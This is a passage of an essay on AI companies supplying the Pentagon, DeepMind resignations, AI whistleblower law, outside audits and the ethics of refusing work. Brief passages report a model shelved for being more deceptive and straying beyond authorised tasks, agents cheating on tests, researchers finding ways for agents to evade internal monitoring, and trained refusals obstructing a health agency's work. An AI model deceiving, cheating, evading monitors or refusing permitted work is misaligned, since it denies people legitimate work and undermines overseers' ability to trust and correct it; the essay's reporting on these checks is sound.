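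By the first two tests, the refusal changed supply, and the change has lasted so far. But the customer cut off the supply, including for uses nobody had objected to. The refusal also quickly failed the third test. Anthropic had been the only AI contractor with models running on classified networks, according to Platformer, yet OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the day of the ban. *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had agreements on classified work with eight companies by 1 May. Replacing Claude probably took the military time and effort, but anyone the two limits might have protected now depended on the terms the other companies had accepted.

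Anthropic told the courts that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts. That is far more than Google lost by leaving Maven, and the government imposed much of it on purpose.

### The question about Venezuela

One of the Pentagon's complaints concerned a question that an Anthropic executive had apparently asked Palantir about Claude's role in the operation of 3 January 2026, in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, a Pentagon under-secretary, wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

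Commanders have good reason to worry that a supplier might withdraw during an operation. Michael also said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits if officers telephoned for permission, which would be a terrible arrangement in combat. But a careful supplier should at least ask what a customer does with its product. If a single question can count as evidence that the supplier is a security risk, other companies will be reluctant to ask.

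### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. The law in her case concerned the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. She found that Anthropic could not reach, change or switch off a model once the military had installed it, and that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public. She also cited an email about a new contract in which Michael told Amodei, the day after the designation, "I think we are very close here". The government was meanwhile discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in cyber defence.

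Michael answered publicly that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The other designation was still in force, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. This second law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its use. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that the person's motives do not matter and found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions.

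Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law to cover deceptive sabotage, not a contractor's open enforcement of limits that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology industry association, also objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of their legal position.

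Her warning is the part that matters most to other suppliers. A firm that refuses a customer's terms has always risked losing the contract. Under this ruling it can also lose the right to supply other contractors' military work, which makes another refusal less likely. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree.

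### Limits on a network the supplier cannot see

Judge Lin also found in the lawsuit that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts once its model was running on a military network, and that its usage limits there were purely contractual. Claude Gov, the version it supplied to national security agencies, gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the software could not block anything.

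| Limit | How it works | On a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer teaches the model to refuse some requests | Still works, but the customer can test for refusals and demand a different version |
| Live monitoring | Software detects harmful use and may block it | The supplier sees nothing and cannot step in |
| Contract term | The customer promises not to do something | Depends on the customer's honesty, or on a leak |
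| Next version | The supplier declines to deliver an update | Leaves the installed model running |

Refusals that a developer trains into a model can change what a customer gets from it, even when nobody monitors how the customer uses it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The case shows that built-in refusals can also obstruct people doing valuable work.

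A contract term is weaker but still useful. A military lawyer advising an officer on a surveillance programme might rule out a tool whose contract forbids that use. If a breach became public, the supplier would have grounds to end the contract, as Microsoft did. Both depend on someone inside the customer's organisation being honest or talking, and classified work gives people strong reasons not to talk. The contracts themselves can also be hard to see. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) relies on records that The Intercept had to sue to obtain.

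The Pentagon's fear of a remote "kill switch" seems odd, because Anthropic had less control over its model than Microsoft had over Azure. The appeals court accepted a narrower concern, that Anthropic shapes each new Claude through training and the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The court was right about this, so an AI developer's main leverage over a classified customer is the customer's need for the next model, and that leverage weakens if a rival has an equally good one.

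### Google's contract of April 2026

In late April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The contract names two uses for which the technology "should not be used": mass surveillance inside the United States, and autonomous weapons that people do not properly supervise. Lawyers told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, added that Google must remove technical safeguards that block lawful government uses. If he is right, Google has given up the limits set by a model's training as well as those set by contract.

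OpenAI's deal seems to have been somewhat stricter. OpenAI said the deal protected the same red lines as Anthropic's. Bullock thought it gave a contractual guarantee against some kinds of domestic mass surveillance, though OpenAI had published only part of the text. Staff and customers protested anyway, and at least one senior employee resigned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. The protest may have changed some of the terms, but OpenAI still supplied the Pentagon.

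Nearly 600 Google employees signed an open letter when news of the company's likely deal leaked, and the number of signatures later reached about 1,000. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the American military and will continue to do so. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the memo did not explicitly acknowledge the contract and that many colleagues still didn't know about it.

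### Alex Turner's counteroffer

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent about two months trying to prevent this contract. His *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) explains that he at first wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the federal immigration agencies whose officers had killed two people in January. He thought the company would not care if a hundred ordinary engineers resigned, but might listen to ten who were very hard to replace, or even to one.

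Turner had in mind Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project. In 2018 Dean, DeepMind and its head, Demis Hassabis, pledged not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean, partly by writing to people who had reacted with a heart to his posts on an internal discussion channel. Dean signed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, which took some courage for a Google executive. According to Transformer's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind Pentagon deal then quit*, Turner also wanted Dean to threaten to leave if Google signed with the Pentagon, but doesn't think he did.

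Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal containing contract language on weapons and surveillance, along with ways to check that the government complied. He says experts in military and surveillance law praised it. He sent it to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff, but Turner heard nothing useful from them before Google signed. Managers had told him that Google would not accept such a deal.

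Turner had no more success outside the company. At a conference in Paris in February, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned for years against autonomous weapons, agreed to seek a statement from the association he chairs. The organisers promised a vote of its members, but Turner says the vote never took place and the statement never came. This is one participant's account, and the people he criticises may have had reasons he did not know about.

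Turner anticipates the objection that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms even if Google had offered them. It very likely would have, since it had just banned a company over two limits. But Google would then have been the second major developer to refuse, leaving the Pentagon with fewer good models to choose from, and Turner saw the value of this. The German porcelain makers of 1933 were in much the same position, since each could resist the Nazi Party more easily while its main rival also resisted.

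Hassabis has said that "nothing's changed about our principles", but Turner points out that Hassabis co-wrote the 2025 post that removed the ban on weapons. Google may still intend to avoid the uses its contract advises against, but it has no right to enforce that principle, so the principle is little help to an engineer who wants to know what the model will do.

### Resignations, June to October 2026

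Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*, reported in June that a Google director had resigned over the Pentagon contracts, calling the decision "unavoidable". Turner published his essay in July, after leaving. In August Dean also left, and Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman. Turner believes Dean honoured his pledge by leaving, but acknowledges that nothing public connects his departure with the contract. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, puts the August departures in the context of DeepMind's technical and management troubles.

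Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, resigned in October. According to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, she objected to what Google was already doing, unlike the researchers who had quit over the danger that AI might turn against humanity. She had joined in 2023 to work on AI for electricity grids, but learning about Nimbus made her question her place in the company. The day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, she stopped working and used up her sick leave and holiday. She urged her colleagues in a letter to "stay human".

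Her own project had no obvious military use. But a general-purpose model combines many separate improvements into one product that goes to both hospitals and the army. Georg Reinl declined the military part of his job at Topf by refusing to make aircraft parts. An engineer in her position cannot do the same, so she can only accept all of the work or leave.

Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reports that the BBC spoke to several other DeepMind staff who had resigned or were about to. Google had done little to publicize the contract, but the departures kept it in the news for six months. None of them is known to have changed what Google supplies.

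### The case for supplying

The quarrel was about who decides the limits on military use of Anthropic's AI. Anthropic never disputed that a democracy needs well-equipped armed forces. It had supplied the military for two years, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues for democratic control. His group filed the only brief supporting the government in the appeals court. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but he thinks it cannot embed itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but have no say over the head of an AI company. This is a good argument against a supplier that interferes during a war. It is much less persuasive against one that states its limits before the sale and offers to leave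 if the customer dislikes them, because Thayer accepts that companies may decline government business.

The argument also relies on "lawful" being a meaningful limit. In a brief supporting Anthropic, the civil-liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) argue that existing law does not adequately protect people in the United States from AI surveillance. Legal experts told Nolan that agencies can already buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice could amount to mass surveillance. Congress could settle the matter by passing a law, but until it does, the term "all lawful uses" mostly leaves the decision to the officials who want the tool.

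Another argument for supplying these systems is that a company that takes part keeps some influence. Anthropic's history supports this to some extent, since the Pentagon accepted its two limits for a long time and granted it a top-secret clearance while they were in force. But the influence lasted only until the Pentagon objected to the limits. Turner's attempt to use his influence inside Google achieved even less.

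Suppliers can also say that a rival will do the work if they don't. Hegseth said so at the February 2026 meeting, and the events of that week proved him right. Google could add that it might be treated as Anthropic was if it refused. That is a better excuse than most suppliers in this history have had, though a company of Google's size could have survived losing its Pentagon business far more easily than Anthropic could.

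### Which protests changed supply

Maven was the only case in which staff pressure alone changed what a company supplied, and Google had little to lose by giving in. Its first Maven contract was reportedly worth about $9 million, less than its hourly revenue, although managers hoped for much more later. Its AI engineers were hard to replace, and nobody in the government threatened to punish it for leaving.

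About one Google employee in 20 signed the Maven letter, while about one in 200 signed the 2026 letter. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. She added that layoffs had weakened the staff, and that companies now think AI may be able to replace engineers. Threats to resign put less pressure on a company that hopes to replace its engineers.

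Reporters supplied the evidence that had been missing at Microsoft: the name of a unit, the data it was storing and where it was stored. An existing rule plainly covered the case, so Microsoft could cut off one unit and keep the rest of the business. The Nimbus protesters wanted to end an entire contract that Google reportedly had no right to suspend. Protesters who want a result may do better to document one forbidden use than to demand that the company leave an industry, even if the larger demand is right.

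Anthropic's refusal shows that a company can hold to a limit when its leaders want to, at least for a while and at great expense. But neither that refusal nor any of the other protests is known to have stopped the customer from getting the capability elsewhere. That would have required the other capable suppliers to refuse too. OpenAI announced its deal one day after Anthropic refused, while Turner was trying to persuade Google to be the second company to refuse.

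## Whistleblower law, outside checks and the choice to leave, from 2024

The reporters who exposed Unit 8200's use of Microsoft's cloud relied on leaked documents and insiders willing to talk. Insiders can lose a great deal by talking. In 2024 OpenAI wanted Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that he refused, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story.

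In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, because those laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and creating the risks that worried the signatories was not yet illegal.

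### What an employee may report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train the largest AI models. Any employee may report a breach of the law, such as a false statement about the company's safety measures. The law also protects some warnings about dangers that break no rule, but only if they come from a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a covered employee may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, a list that does not include the press.

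SB 53 also requires the danger to be catastrophic, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must cause the harm by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. The law excludes lawful activity by the federal government. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law also excludes crimes that a person directs a model to commit, whatever their scale.

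An engineer who discovered that an interior ministry was using a model to hunt demonstrators would probably have nothing to report under this part of the law, because officials would be directing the system and the arrests would not be a single incident. The engineer would need to find another law that someone had broken.

For people who do qualify, the protection is fairly good. A large developer must run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and tell its directors about the reports every quarter. In court, an employee need only show that the report contributed to the punishment, and the company must then prove that it would have done the same without the report. But the state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for one with revenue above $500 million, so the employee's own lawsuit is a more serious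 threat.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has no whistleblower protections of its own (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*). An earlier version did (Whistleblower Network News, *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*, 2025). Workers there can still use the state's general labour law, which is in some ways better than California's. The labour law covers any "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum number of deaths, and protects someone who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" the dangerous practice (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*).

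That right to refuse matters more to an engineer in a supply chain than any hotline. A New York engineer could decline a dangerous task and have a legal claim if the company retaliated. But the law covers only the employer's own practices, and it isn't clear that a court would treat selling a model to a foreign police force as a danger to public health or safety.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which also takes effect in January 2027, mostly copies California's whistleblower rules. The state's general whistleblower law, like New York's, separately protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger.

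The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. An insider may report to the company or the authorities, and may go public if they fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. But the report must concern a breach, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect whistleblowers who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has its own section on retaliation. In August 2026, all three were still proposals.

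Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, support Grassley's bill but find several gaps in it. A whistleblower warning of a danger would have to show that the company "failed to appropriately respond", so the company could cite almost any response as a defence. The bill doesn't explicitly protect refusal. It also doesn't stop employers from using a worker's visa as a threat, a serious omission in an industry that employs many foreign engineers.

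### Contractors and suppliers' staff

The people upstream and downstream of a model developer get much less protection than its own staff, except in Europe.

| Law | Independent contractors | Staff of component suppliers or outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | No |
| New York's labour law | Yes, if they are not employers themselves | Only for reports about their own employer |
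| Illinois | Not as "covered employees" | Only for reports about their own employer, under the general law |
| EU directive | Yes | Yes |
| Proposed federal act | Yes | Not against retaliation by the developer |

A data labeller at a subcontractor in California could therefore see what the footage shows and have no protection under SB 53 for reporting it. Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly would have counted contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers as employees if they worked on the risk of critical harm, but the law that passed does not.

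Congress has dealt with this problem before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected people who reported fraud at publicly traded companies. According to Gitau and colleagues, officials read it so narrowly that they dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later held that it also covered contractors' employees.

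Engineers on American government contracts are better protected than most because a separate federal law covers employees of contractors and subcontractors who report wrongdoing, except on work for the intelligence agencies. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to protect contractors' staff from reprisals ordered by federal officials, according to congress.wiki's *Record* (2026). Newsroom America reports that the House listed a whistleblower bill for its floor on 30 November.

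### Whether protection and rewards reduce wrongdoing

The best evidence on whistleblowing comes from fraud cases. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases in health care and 14 per cent elsewhere. The obvious difference is that health companies bill the government for a great deal, and under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the government can keep a share of what it recovers. Congress passed the Act in 1863 because suppliers were cheating the Union army. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

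Protection alone had not kept these employees safe. Of those who gave their names, 82 per cent said their company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their jobs.

Rewards for whistleblowers also seem to deter fraud. In 2010 Congress began offering whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of large penalties for securities violations. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Berger and Lee compared companies newly exposed to such rewards with companies that already faced similar state laws. The likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12 to 22 per cent in the newly exposed group relative to the others. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, the economist Jetson Leder-Luis estimated that about $1.9 billion of whistleblower settlements over Medicare, the American health programme for older people, had deterred about $19 billion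 of improper spending.

The figures for protection without rewards are less certain. A 2017 study for the European Commission estimated that a lack of whistleblower protection was costing the EU between €5.8 billion and €9.6 billion a year in lost benefits in public procurement. That estimate depends on assumptions about how much corruption exists and how many people would report it.

None of the AI laws in the table offers a reward. Adding one would probably produce more reports of false safety statements, which resemble accounting fraud. It would do much less about customers who use a product to persecute people. Fraud has powerful victims, either investors or the treasury, who want to know about it and can recover the money. When Emil Sehm read Tesch's travel report in 1942, the only authorities he could have told supported the killing.

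### Checks that don't need a brave employee

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

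This changed what OpenAI supplied without anyone having to resign or leak anything. It delayed a release rather than cancelling it, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. A release standard should work that way if the later model was better. When the security startup Gray Swan tested agents for cheating in December, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of any model on its public tracker, 0.8 per cent of runs. This is only mildly encouraging, because there is no comparable figure for the shelved model.

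OpenAI's testers could examine the model's behaviour but not the intentions of its future customers. A model that never deceives anyone or exceeds its instructions would do well on tests like these, and it would also be very useful to a secret police force. The company also sets its own standard and can lower it.

Outside reviewers have less to lose by giving bad news. In October the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic showed METR but withheld from the public made METR think that the company's monitoring was weaker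 than the public evidence suggested. METR's review was constrained by the limits of Anthropic's own methods, and METR was not confident that those methods would detect a higher risk. The review is not known to have delayed or changed any model.

Another METR project had a clearer result. Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. They had deep access and found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI has since said that it monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Like the road tests that caught Volkswagen, the project tested the system itself rather than relying on the company's description of it. However, METR needs a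 laboratory's permission to do this kind of testing, whereas anyone could test a Volkswagen on the road.

From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, payment may not depend on the audit's result, and the auditor must get access to unredacted documents. The developer then removes trade secrets and security details from the report before sending it to the state. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full report.

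The auditor will check whether the company follows its own published framework for catastrophic risk. This could expose a company that skips tests it promised to run. The audit would not cover who the customers are, so a developer could pass while customers used its model to persecute people.

### Leave or stay

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Signing did not require anyone to stop work. They wanted governments to solve a problem that no company can solve by slowing down alone.

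Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, chose to leave in September. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, made the advice general in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. (The engineers who left Google over its military contracts were objecting to what a customer might do with AI, while this dispute was mostly about what AI might do by itself.)

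Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026), he put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent but considered current models low-risk. Staying is consistent with that estimate if he believes that leaving would increase the risk.

Whether that belief is true depends on what the person's work does. A safety researcher who finds a fault and gets a release postponed has reduced the danger, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best recent evidence that people inside can do this. But safety work can also reassure customers and regulators about a product they ought to worry about. METR's review is awkward for people who stay at Anthropic because it attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limits. The models are becoming more capable, so staff who stay for the sake of influence should be able to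 name something their influence has changed.

Neither resignation is known to have changed a model, although public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's. People who leave also lose access to the evidence that made their warnings worth hearing.

### If one engineer refuses

Both sides of this dispute rely on guesses about who would replace a person who leaves. Tesch's lawyer made the replaceability argument, that someone else would have done the same work, when he pleaded for his client's life. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it and a closely related argument in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975).

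A related claim is that one's contribution is too small to matter. Glover imagines a hundred villagers, each with a bowl of a hundred beans, and a hundred armed bandits. One week, each bandit takes one villager's whole lunch. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a difference that anyone could notice. Glover answers that we should divide the harm among the bandits instead of rounding each share down to nothing, so each is still responsible for a hundred beans.

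Derek Parfit turned this into a case about torture in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that raises the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel, and together they cause agony. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if nobody could notice the effect of that act alone.

This seems right, and in software a contribution that looks small may have a large effect. If a ministry is looking for 20,000 demonstrators, an engineer who makes face recognition a tenth of a percentage point better at finding people helps it identify about 20 more of them.

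Replaceability is harder to answer, because here the whole harm may happen without the person. Suppose an integrator's engineer could build a system that would harm 100 people a month for 24 months, until an election removes the government using it. That makes 2,400 people. If the engineer refuses, let *p* be the chance that somebody else does the job, *d* the delay in months, and *s* the monthly harm done by the replacement's version as a share of the original's. If nobody takes over, the project dies. On average, refusing spares

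2,400 − *p* × *s* × 100 × (24 − *d*) people.

| Who takes over | *p* | *d* | *s* | People spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An equal, at once | 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| An equal, after a month | 100% | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Almost certainly someone, nearly as good | 95% | 1 | 0.95 | 324 |
| Probably someone, clearly weaker | 90% | 3 | 0.8 | 888 |
| Perhaps someone, after a long search | 50% | 6 | 0.8 | 1,680 |
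| Someone more zealous, at once | 100% | 0 | 1.1 | −240 |

The argument succeeds completely in the first row. It nearly succeeds for the Tulsa pharmacy that stopped making execution drugs, since Missouri found another pharmacy within days. In the third row, the engineer could truthfully say that someone else would almost certainly do the job, but refusing would still spare 324 people on average, because the harm is so large that even a small chance of no replacement matters.

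In the last row, refusing makes things worse, as in a case Bernard Williams described in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist, can take a job in a weapons laboratory that he thinks should not exist, and he knows that a keener man will get it if he refuses. Williams thought that a calculation of consequences leaves out the important fact that George would be the one doing the work. The argument for taking the job is also easy to abuse, because almost anybody can imagine a worse successor. An engineer who takes the job for this reason should actually be working more slowly or building in limits, whereas Prüfer and Sander competed to do the opposite.

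The value of a delay depends on why the harm ends. Here an election ends it, so the ministry can't make up a lost month. If the ministry were working through a fixed list of 2,400 names with no deadline, a month's delay would only postpone the arrests.

One safety researcher who follows Bengio's advice may be easy to replace, but if a few hundred left at once, there would not be enough qualified people to take their places, at least until AI can do their jobs. That shortage is also the main danger when safety staff leave, because their posts may go to weaker successors or stay empty. Bengio's advice is therefore safest for people whose work mostly makes the models more capable, and most doubtful for those who can still stop a release.
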